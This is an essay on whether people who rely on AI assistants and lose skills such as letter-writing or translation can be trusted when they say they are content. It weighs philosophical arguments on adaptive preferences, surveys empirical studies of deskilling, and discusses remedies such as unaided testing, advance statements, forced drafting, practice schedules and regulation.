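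Danaher argues in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* that nobody else can second-guess whether an option has made us happy. This is plausible if it means that the letter writer knows whether she is happy now. But if she says that the AI *made* her happy, she is comparing her life with one in which she kept writing, and she can be as wrong about that life as Marsh may be about Australia.

Claims about a whole group need still more evidence, because its members may disagree. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who says that his own disabilities would be bad even if there were no stigma. Even if only 5% or 10% of disabled people dislike their disability because of its physical effects, that could lower the group's average well-being. An employer who announces that AI has left the staff no worse off is making such a claim, and the contentment of a few employees isn't enough evidence for it.

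### Reflection and bargaining

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences, starting from a presumption that they are rational, partly because people's preferences generally respond to their past choices. Ann Levey, another philosopher, loves meatloaf because she grew up eating her mother's, and this is no reason for her to stop. Bruckner asks whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. He later added that the reflection must cover how the preference formed as well as what it is for.

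The letter writer could pass this test. If she were told that she stopped valuing letters because the AI was handy and her skill had faded, she might answer, "Yes, probably, and I'd still rather have the evenings." Bruckner points out that what causes someone to form a preference may differ from what causes them to keep it. She may have started delegating out of laziness and continued because it gives her time to read to her children at bedtime.

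Bruckner admits that he hasn't settled how much reflection is enough. People can calmly endorse something irrational, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be asking too much. People can also change what they mean by a word while they reflect. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences involve this error, because people alter the content of the reasons behind them. Suppose the letter writer says that she cares about good letters as much as ever. If by "good" she used to mean that the reader would feel understood and now means that nothing is misspelt, her reason has changed even though she still describes it the same way. An observer can catch this by showing her one of her old letters and asking her to explain what is good about it.

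People can also know that their options are poor and choose sensibly among them. In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan objects to the picture of women in restrictive cultures as dupes of patriarchy. She describes women who veil and live in seclusion, dislike parts of it, and still have reasons to comply, because these practices give them standing in their community that they would lose if they stopped veiling. Khader, whose definition of adaptive preferences involves a conflict with basic flourishing, also accepts that people strike reasonable bargains in bad conditions.

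A junior lawyer whose firm expects forty letters a day is in a milder version of this position. She can't write them all herself and keep her job, so she lets an AI write them, and an observer who calls her preference adaptive has mistaken a bargain for an adaptive preference. But unlike the women Narayan describes, who feel the burden of the veil every day, the lawyer is giving up a skill that she may not test for years. An observer can therefore treat her choice as a bargain only if the lawyer has some idea of what she is losing.

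We can believe that she chose well without approving of the forty letters. Jessica Begon, a political philosopher, points out that a preference can be a poor guide to what somebody is entitled to without being irrational or bad for them. In her chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she separates these "justice" cases from "well-being" cases, and holds that only the preferences in the well-being cases are irrational. So the lawyer may be right that she is doing well, and the firm may still owe its junior staff time to learn to write.

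### What Socrates said about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful. The king says they will rely on marks on a page and seem wise without being so. People who worry about AI can expect to hear this story, because hardly anyone now regrets the invention of writing.

The argument is odd here because it relies on an absence of regret. People who grew up reading have never had the memory of someone trained to recite epics, so they are in the same position as the student who always had an AI. Better evidence that writing was worth the loss of memory is that, as Danaher says, it let people preserve their thoughts, pass them on, and criticise and build on one another's. We can see those benefits in libraries and laboratories without asking readers how they feel. The king may have been right that writing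 would weaken memory but overestimated how much that mattered.

Danaher doesn't think the story shows that worries about AI are unfounded. Writing and AI may change how people think in different ways, and Socrates looks foolish only to people who know how writing turned out, which nobody yet knows about AI. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai and colleagues go further and claim that AI differs from earlier tools in three ways.

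AI differs from earlier tools in scope. Writing took over memory and the calculator took over arithmetic, but AI can take over the analysis, evaluation and decisions that those tools served, although the king was already worried about wisdom as well as memory. How much this matters for a particular person depends on how much she hands over. The letter writer delegates six letters a year and makes her other decisions herself, so for her AI is about as narrow as a calculator. Other people ask a chatbot what to think of each quarrel, job and symptom. This affects whether to believe them when they say they are content, because they may no longer be able to judge whether they have lost anything, as someone who has forgotten long division still can.

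Commercial incentives are another reason for doubt. Margondai and colleagues say that companies mostly deploy AI in products built for engagement, whereas calculators were not designed to keep people using them for as long as possible. But many other trades also profit from customers who can't or don't do something themselves, such as baking bread or filing a tax return. Danaher accepts that the profit motive is a reason for concern, but points out that churches and states have long had great power over people's choices, and that a few well-known companies are easier to hold to account. A company's ability to act on its motive in every conversation may be new. That ability is a good reason to distrust the company's satisfaction figures, but we can infer little from it about whether a given customer is worse off.

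Margondai and colleagues consider the most fundamental difference to be that an AI can model its user. Each exchange with a personalised system improves its model of the person, while the person gets less practice. They grant that this isn't true of systems that retain nothing about their users. There is also a partial precedent in the secretary who, after twenty years, knows how her employer writes when he may have forgotten. And the loss of skill doesn't depend on the AI's model of the user. The letter writer's skill fades from lack of practice, so it will fade just as fast if the AI keeps no record of her between letters.

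Modelling could affect her contentment, however. A system that learns what pleases her can keep matching her taste even as her taste declines, so she may never receive a letter that makes her wonder. Researchers could test this by turning on an assistant's memory for a random half of its users. If both groups lost the same amount of skill but the users with memory on were less likely to notice, then memory would be making the loss harder to notice, and an observer should trust those users' contentment less. Until someone runs this test, the effect remains a reasonable suspicion.

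### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills are safe to lose. Sharma and colleagues' example of a sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is convincing, partly because he doesn't need the old skill to check the new method. He can see whether GPS has brought him to the right harbour. He also knows that he can't use a sextant. The letter writer will find it harder to check, since she can't tell from her brother's reply whether he felt understood.

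People who rely on GPS can lose more than the ability to navigate by the stars. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Dahmani and Bohbot, who found poorer spatial memory in people who had relied more on GPS, both in a single comparison and over three years. Margondai and colleagues warn that several of the studies they cite are correlational, so cause and effect may be reversed. Someone who can no longer picture their own city has lost an ability they might use every day.

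The sailor's other risk is that the GPS fails. Danaher treats this as the main cost of outsourcing tasks that people value only for their results, and says the decision depends on how likely a breakdown is and how bad it would be. If practice costs $c$ hours a year, and $p$ is the chance each year of needing the skill when the tool isn't there, practising is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $L$ is what being without the skill would cost on that occasion, counted in hours. Suppose practice takes ten hours a year and the chance of needing the skill is one in fifty. Practising then pays only if being caught without it would be as bad as losing 500 hours. For a sailor out of sight of land it easily could be. The letter writer would send one clumsy letter.

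This calculation leaves out any value in doing the task oneself. Danaher is happy to let his bank's software track his spending, because he found budgeting tedious, did it badly, and now saves more each month. He would avoid AI help where the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability would spread widely, and the practical benefit is slight. His hardest case is affectionate messages. The philosopher Evan Selinger objects to apps that send them automatically, because part of such a message's value is that the sender was thinking of the recipient. Danaher suggests that people keep writing some of them themselves.

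He also notices that people did plenty of things without thinking before they had AI. An automatic "I love you too" doesn't involve much more attention than a reply generated by an app. So an observer should ask what the letter writer's letters were like before she used AI. If she copied the same three sentences of sympathy into every card, the AI has replaced very little, and she has good reason not to mind.

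### Fifty-one people who use a chatbot every day

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how satisfied users explain themselves. The researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Participants recorded examples of their use, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, sometimes adding a session with a friend or relative. Google paid for the study, and several of the researchers work there.

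Most participants felt more able to shape their lives, and this mattered more to them than the chatbot's mistakes. Rhonda owns a small business. Her chatbot promised her a presentation for investors but failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt that it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

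Many had also noticed possible downsides. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." He and the others weren't planning to change what they did. This looks more like the bargaining that Narayan describes than like the fox's contempt for grapes, which is a reason not to assume that contented users have overlooked the downsides.

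Beacock and colleagues didn't test anyone's abilities, and they warn that some of the gains may be illusory or consist of confidence without new skills. Their sample was also small, and they chose people who had taken up AI earlier and more fully than most. But some of the participants' claims are much easier to check than others. Charmaine said that her colleagues had noticed her speaking differently and thinking more broadly. If she does so in meetings without a chatbot, she has gained an unaided ability. Sheilagh, a musician, said it felt as if the AI was invested in her growth, but she would probably feel the same about any system that had learnt to encourage her.

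People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, and their reports are the hardest to judge. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her advisor and her "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Her enthusiasm might reflect adaptation to a life with too few people in it. To judge whether it does, the order of events matters more than how strongly she feels. If she was already isolated when she turned to the chatbot, the alternative was facing her troubles alone, and she may be quite right that it has helped. The answer would be different if she had stopped calling her friend because the chatbot was easier.

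The study also includes someone whose *dissatisfaction* seems unreliable. Lila repeatedly revised work emails with a chatbot, convinced that whatever it wrote was far better than anything she could write. A person who underrates her own ability may give it up without regret because she thinks she is losing nothing. Checking only for overconfidence would miss cases like hers.

### A diagnosis that nothing could refute

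A critic of AI could treat a user's regret as proof of harm, and its absence as proof that the harm has gone too deep for the user to notice. On this view no user could ever say anything that counted against the diagnosis. Probability theory rules it out. The overall chance that someone has been harmed is an average of the chances for people who feel regret and people who don't:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{regret})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{regret}) + P(\text{no regret})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no regret})$$

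If regret is evidence that AI has harmed someone, the absence of regret must be at least weak evidence that it hasn't, because users with regret and users without it can't both have a higher rate of harm than users overall. Suppose AI has harmed 30 out of 100 users. Twenty of the 100 feel regret, and 12 of those 20, or 60%, are among the harmed. That leaves 18 harmed people among the 80 who feel no regret, or 22.5%, which is below the overall rate of 30%.

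The critic may still be suspicious of particular kinds of calm. Suppose 20 of the 80 calm users greatly overestimate what they can do unaided, and nine of those 20 (45%) have been harmed. That leaves nine harmed among the other 60, or 15%. A critic who becomes more suspicious of people who misjudge themselves therefore has to become more trusting of people who don't.

This only works if the critic says in advance which answers would count in the user's favour. Margondai and colleagues do this for their proposed threshold by describing results that would refute it. They need to do the same for their definition of preference inversion, because otherwise an observer can interpret any response short of grief as "discounting" a loss.

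Defenders of AI can make the same mistake in reverse. If they dismiss Travis's worry as a repeat of the old panic about writing, and cite everyone else's contentment as proof that AI is harmless, then nothing a user says could change their minds.

### When to accept that someone is content

The most useful thing to find out is whether the person knows what they have lost. If the letter writer can predict fairly accurately how readers will rate her unaided letters, and can say what the AI's letters lack in terms those readers recognise, then her saying that she doesn't mind isn't due to ignorance. She would need to be able to recognise the qualities that a test score measures, not just know the score.

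Another good sign is that she could realistically regain the skill. If she could do so in a few weeks, has the time, and knows all this, her preference isn't like that of the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. Being able to go back only in theory doesn't count for much. The software engineers who keep planning to rely less on AI, and keep failing, are free to stop only in that sense.

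Another test is whether she still approves of relying on the AI after trying the alternative. Withdrawal tests have their own biases, but if she has written unaided long enough to become good at it again and still chooses the AI, she has made the comparison that Marsh says most people can't make.

If these findings were independent, and each were twice as likely in people whom AI hasn't harmed as in people it has, together they would lower a 30% chance of harm to about 5%. But someone who knows what she has lost is also more likely to have thought about going back, so the findings aren't independent and the true figure would be somewhat higher.

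An observer shouldn't demand all three from everyone. A retired surgeon can't go back to operating and may still be right to be content. If the AI writes six letters a year for the woman, it would be enough that she can tell her old letters from the AI's and still likes her evenings. Someone who has handed over most of their decisions has more to lose, so an observer would want to see them make a few alone before trusting their contentment.

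If the letter writer meets these standards, an observer may still believe that losing the skill was bad for her, as someone who holds an objective list theory of well-being might. The observer then has to explain why writing letters matters so much, and can no longer say that she would agree if she understood what she really wanted.

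## Acting on a loss that nobody regrets

Companies and regulators usually learn that a product is doing damage when somebody objects. Customers complain, ratings fall, or people start buying something else. If the letter writer and the translator don't mind what they have lost, none of this happens.

Some signs can even improve as the loss grows. The translator gained 1 point from delegating in her first year and nearly 3 in her fifth, only because she had become a worse translator. The company that sells her the AI would see her becoming a more loyal customer. Homework marks can mislead a school in a similar way. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which Strömberg and colleagues estimated that students who took up AI got higher homework marks and lower closed-book exam marks. The estimates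 rest on assumptions about how those students would have done without AI, but a school that looked only at homework would have had no reason to act.

Demand for an alternative may not appear either. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) describes pilots who get few chances to fly by hand, lose confidence, and so prefer the automation, which makes the loss worse. Even a customer who wants to stay in practice may not buy the product that would help. In the translator's case, practising one day a week brings her 10.8 points in the first year, compared with 11 if she delegates everything. A company that tested both versions for a year would drop the one with practice, although that version would have left her 10.5 points better off over five years. De Jong (2026) adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that organisations will be under pressure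 to choose a rival's tool if it gives the same help without the extra steps.

Anyone who waits for complaints may wait too long. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that we shouldn't wait for clear cases of slow harms such as deskilling before acting, partly because researchers still lack good ways of measuring them. That is a good argument for precautions that place little burden on people. But it would justify almost any measure against almost any product, so the more a measure burdens or restricts people, the more evidence it should need.

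### Telling people how they do without the AI

The mildest response is to tell people how well they perform without the AI and let them decide what to do. They can't easily work this out from their everyday results with it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, participants systematically performed better with AI than they did once they no longer had it.

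The closest test of this response is in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions, most with an AI assistant. After each problem, some of those with the assistant read a short message about how they had used it, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. The message didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Among people who had just asked for a complete answer, 56% of those who got messages asked for another on the next problem, compared with 70% of those who got none. In a test without AI straight afterwards, people who had received messages got about 65% of the answers right, and other AI users got 60%.

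The benefit in the test is uncertain, since the confidence interval just includes no effect. People who received messages did no better than people who had practised without AI. The messages described how people had used the assistant but included no unaided results, and they didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their own scores. They may therefore have changed a habit without correcting a mistaken belief. Maier and colleagues also tried awarding ten points for a correct answer reached with little or no help and one point if the AI had supplied it. People then used the assistant less, but there was no sign that they did better in the test.

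Teaching people to ask for a different kind of help can change their habits for longer. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students in a programming course were briefly taught to write prompts that would help them learn. Their prompts improved by 8 to 51 percentage points, depending on how actively the instruction involved them, and the improvement was still visible six weeks later. But the study measured how the students used AI, so they may have been no better at programming without it.

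Testing how well she writes without AI would take the letter writer an afternoon and hurt her pride a little. She might read the result and carry on as before, which is up to her. Someone like Lila, who was convinced that any chatbot wrote better emails than she could, might be pleased to learn that she writes better than she thought.

### Asking in advance what people want to keep

Telling people about a loss does little if they have already stopped caring, so the record of standards that people make before relying on an AI could also serve as an advance statement for the AI to follow. New users could state which abilities they want to keep, how much time they would spend on each, and whether they want a reminder even if they later lose interest. If they weren't asked about time, most people would say they want to keep everything, because wishing takes no effort.

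The letter writer might have offered to spend an hour a month writing condolences and apologies herself, but no time on complaints to the gas company. Her AI would then write the complaints immediately but ask her for her own draft of a condolence letter.

No trial seems to have tested such statements, though researchers have given similar advice. In Pillay (2026), *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, recommends that people think about which uses of AI involve their identity. Margondai and colleagues suggest that people deliberately work without AI in areas they consider part of who they are.

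New users may guess wrongly about what they will miss, so a statement should expire after a couple of years, and its author should be able to cancel it sooner. A short delay before the cancellation takes effect would help to distinguish a change of mind from a moment of tiredness. The AI would keep asking the letter writer for drafts until a week after she cancelled, but she could still have any single letter written at once, since a condolence can't wait.

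### Answering before the AI does

Some designs require users to give their own answer before they see the AI's. In the clinical version that Margondai and colleagues describe, a doctor records a preliminary diagnosis and then sees the AI's, along with where the two agree and differ. The doctor gets some practice with every patient, and the preliminary diagnoses form a continuous record of unaided judgement. However, doctors who know that the AI's answer is coming may not try very hard, so the record could exaggerate a decline in skill. Answering first may also help people remember. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) cites research in which people recalled more when they attempted an answer before looking it up.

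The best-known experiment on such designs predates today's chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs each added a step before people saw the suggestion. One required them to make their own choice first, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third had them click a button.

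| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Designs meant to make people think | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

These designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing bad advice. But they made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions, most of which the AI got right. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

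Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most. The average ratings were close, though the finding is often retold as users simply disliking these designs. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the thinking designs 3.6 out of 5 and the immediate suggestions 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave working without AI 3.1.

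Buçinca and colleagues didn't test anyone's ability later, and most studies since have also lasted a single session. Trattner reports an exception, a study of claim checking in which 474 of 552 adults came back after a median of eight days. He detected no advantage for people who had been required to judge claims before seeing the AI's verdict, although the result was too uncertain to rule one out. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gives some indirect support for delaying access to AI. People who had AI from the start of a task remembered less of the documents they were using, even when they had enough time.

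Requiring an answer every time may also stop working. De Jong warns that people could get used to the request, as they do to computer warnings, and type anything to get past it. Someone who reflects only when prompted may never learn to do so alone. A gentler obstacle might be enough. The assistant in the fractions experiment gave hints unless people explicitly asked for the complete answer. Of the people who had access to it without messages or the special points scheme, including some who never used it, fewer than 40% ever asked for a complete answer. As a group, they didn't score significantly lower on the test than people without AI.

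### Practising without the AI

For people who once had a skill, the remedy is in principle simply to restore the practice that the AI displaced, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes in its discussion of medical training.

Airlines faced this problem decades ago. In a 1997 talk, the American Airlines captain Warren Vanderburgh called pilots who depended on automation "children of the magenta line", after the course line on the cockpit display. Vanderburgh's team attributed 68% of the problems they reviewed to mismanaged automation (Schooling, 2026, *Who's Flying the Plane?*). He wanted pilots to keep using automation, but to choose between flying by hand, the autopilot and the full flight computer, and to step down a level when the situation called for it. Pilots can do that safely only if they have kept up their skills at the lower level.

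How often people need to practise depends on how quickly they forget. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* uses a meta-analysis of 53 studies, in which people who didn't use a skill for a year fell by about 1.4 standard deviations. That would take an average performer below about nine in ten of the original group. A curve fitted to these results puts half of the eventual loss of a cognitive skill within about 48 days, so the share lost after $t$ days is

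$$1 - 2^{-t/48}$$

This comes to 35% after a month and 73% after three months. On these figures, a yearly practice day would come much too late, and a monthly one would be more sensible. But the curve describes people who stopped using a skill altogether. An experienced translator who corrects drafts every day still uses part of her skill and may lose it more slowly.

Practice can also harm other people. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 50 of them. If the doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by 6 percentage points, they miss adenomas in three patients that they would once have found. To prevent this, the hospital switches the AI off in another 200 colonoscopies. If the AI normally raises detection by 4 points, this practice causes the doctors to miss adenomas in eight patients. It would be better to practise on recorded colonoscopies,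 or to have the doctor inspect each section of bowel before the AI marks it.

Margondai and colleagues want AI systems themselves to help people take back control. Their "recovery mechanism" lets a user stop the AI's output, gives them quiet time to think, and then returns the decision and responsibility for it to them. Quiet can restore attention, but Margondai and colleagues accept that it can't rebuild a faded skill, which takes sustained practice. They would therefore transfer full responsibility only to users who have shown they can still do the task. Otherwise, an endoscopist whose AI fails mid-procedure could take the blame for a decline in skill that her hospital allowed.

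In June 2026 Margondai and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated an intervention that prevents this kind of long-term loss. That still appears to be true in October. The fractions experiment tested people immediately, and Trattner's participants returned after about a week. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a suitable trial. Teams would receive an AI tool in random order, and some randomly chosen teams would get extra training to replace the practice they lost. People do keep skills by practising them, but we don't yet know how much practice is enough or whether busy people will keep it up.

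### Limits set by employers, professions and regulators

Some people can't practise unless somebody with authority gives them time for it. The junior lawyer who has to send forty letters a day would fall behind if she wrote ten of them herself, but her firm could lower the target on Fridays. A school or employer can also control when the AI is available. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use* suggests an AI tool for university students that at first only helps them navigate the material and unlocks more features as the deadline approaches.

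Professions can set standards while their members still care about the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in ten countries and found broad support for measures against deskilling, although few of their workplaces used much AI yet. The survey measured opinions, not skill. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an editorial from the field's world federation, in which the federation asks that training preserve the ability to scan and interpret images unaided. It also acknowledges no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

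A regulator can go further and remove the disadvantage that de Jong describes, because a rule binds a company's rivals too. Margondai and colleagues object that existing rules on human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, require a person to be present without specifying how competent that person must be. For high-risk systems, they propose that developers document how a person can take over and that the organisations using the systems report on operators' abilities over time. Accident investigators would also have to ask whether the operator had really been able to take control.

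Rules of this kind can do a lot of harm if they are badly designed. A regulator could force people to maintain a skill that nobody needs any more, as if the accounting firm had kept drilling its staff in the tax rules of 2008. Firms could also train people only to pass the test and let the rest of the skill decline.

### The objection from paternalism

The letter writer could object to nearly all of this on the grounds that her letters are her own business. A company that makes her write a draft before it will help, because it thinks drafting is good for her, is interfering with her choices. De Jong raises a similar worry about professionals. Making an experienced person stop and think may imply that they lack competence, and it is unclear whether the system, the organisation or the professional should decide who needs to.

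The company can't answer her by predicting that she will later be glad she practiced. Practice may change her tastes just as delegating did, and the company is unlikely to accept her present contentment as proof that delegating was right.

A better answer, if she wrote an advance statement, is that the AI is following her instructions when it asks her for a draft. Her consent carries most weight if she foresaw the objection she is now making, as Ulysses foresaw that he would beg his crew to untie him. She might have written, "I'll say I'm too busy. Ask me anyway." Her consent carries much less weight if she ticked a box three years ago without reading it, or if her circumstances have since changed, for example because she had twins. Even good prior consent gives her earlier self some authority over her present self, so she should be able to cancel the arrangement.

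The company can also point out that its measure is easier to reverse than the loss. She can switch off a request for drafts in a few seconds, while getting her skill back could take weeks or years. Staying in practice also leaves both ways of writing letters open to her. But she can't get back the hours she spends practising, and losing a skill she could relearn in a fortnight would hardly limit her options. The argument is therefore strongest when a skill takes a long time to relearn and the user can cancel the measure quickly.

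An endoscopist is in a different position because her patients may need her unaided skill. A hospital that makes her practise for their sake isn't being paternalistic, and she can't waive their interest in a competent doctor by being content to lose the skill. The hospital still has to show that patients depend on the skill, either because the AI is sometimes unavailable or because she is supposed to catch its mistakes. It should also choose the least burdensome measure that works.

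| Response | Letter writer | Endoscopist |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided results | Offer them to her | Require a test and tell her the result |
| Advance statement | Follow it until she cancels | Ask her, but let patients' needs decide |
| Answering before the AI | Only if she chooses it | Require it if trials show that it helps |
| Scheduled practice | Offer it | Require it, on recordings where possible |
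| Outside limits | None | Set a minimum standard of unaided performance |

The letter writer's brother may well prefer her own words, which gives him a reason to ask for them but doesn't entitle a software company to insist on his behalf. The junior lawyer's case falls between those of the other two women, because her future clients will need her judgement but don't depend on it yet.

### What a developer should measure

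A developer who can't rely on immediate approval has to look at what users can do later. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes days or weeks after people take advice, and checking whether users notice errors researchers plant in the AI's answers. They also suggest asking whether users reached their goals and feel well. Those questions are useful, but they would not reveal the letter writer's loss, because she gets her letter every time and feels fine.

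Trattner proposes two quantities for AI tools that help people check claims, and they suit other skills too. Suppose a company randomly gives some translators a version, A, that drafts immediately, and others a version, B, that asks for their own draft first. Some months later, it tests them on new texts, letting a random half of each group use the AI. If $U$ is the average unaided score and $W$ the average score with the AI, then

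$$\text{transfer effect} = U_A - U_B \qquad \text{removal cost of A} = W_A - U_A$$

Say that users of A score 62 without the AI, users of B score 70, and both score 88 with it. The transfer effect is −8, so A has left its users less able to work alone than B would have. A's removal cost is 26. If the company then releases a better model that raises the aided score to 95, the removal cost rises to 33, although nobody has become a worse translator. A high removal cost may therefore mean only that the AI is good. The transfer effect compares A's users with B's, so it would take a baseline test to show whether A's users have got worse since they started.

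The timing and content of the test matter too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave some people an AI for twelve fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. These people then did worse and persisted less than people who had never had it. Removing the AI suddenly shows the immediate effect, but a company should try this only on volunteers, never on customers who have a real letter to send. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) recommends waiting months and then testing people on claims about topics they haven't practised. The test should also give people credit for withholding judgement when the evidence is poor, a skill that a test of remembered answers wouldn't measure.

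A company still can't tell from these measurements which losses matter, but it could use its customers' advance statements to decide. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new users say they want to keep the ability to write difficult letters, and a year later 300 of them still can. The company has failed the other 100. If some of the remaining 600 lose the ability, that needn't count against the product, because they never asked to keep it.

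The company would have an incentive to word the question so that few people said yes. An outside body should therefore write it and make sure that users answer it before they start. The measure could still miss a slower change. If hardly any new users in ten years want to keep the ability, because nobody they know writes such letters alone, the company will have almost no failures to report.
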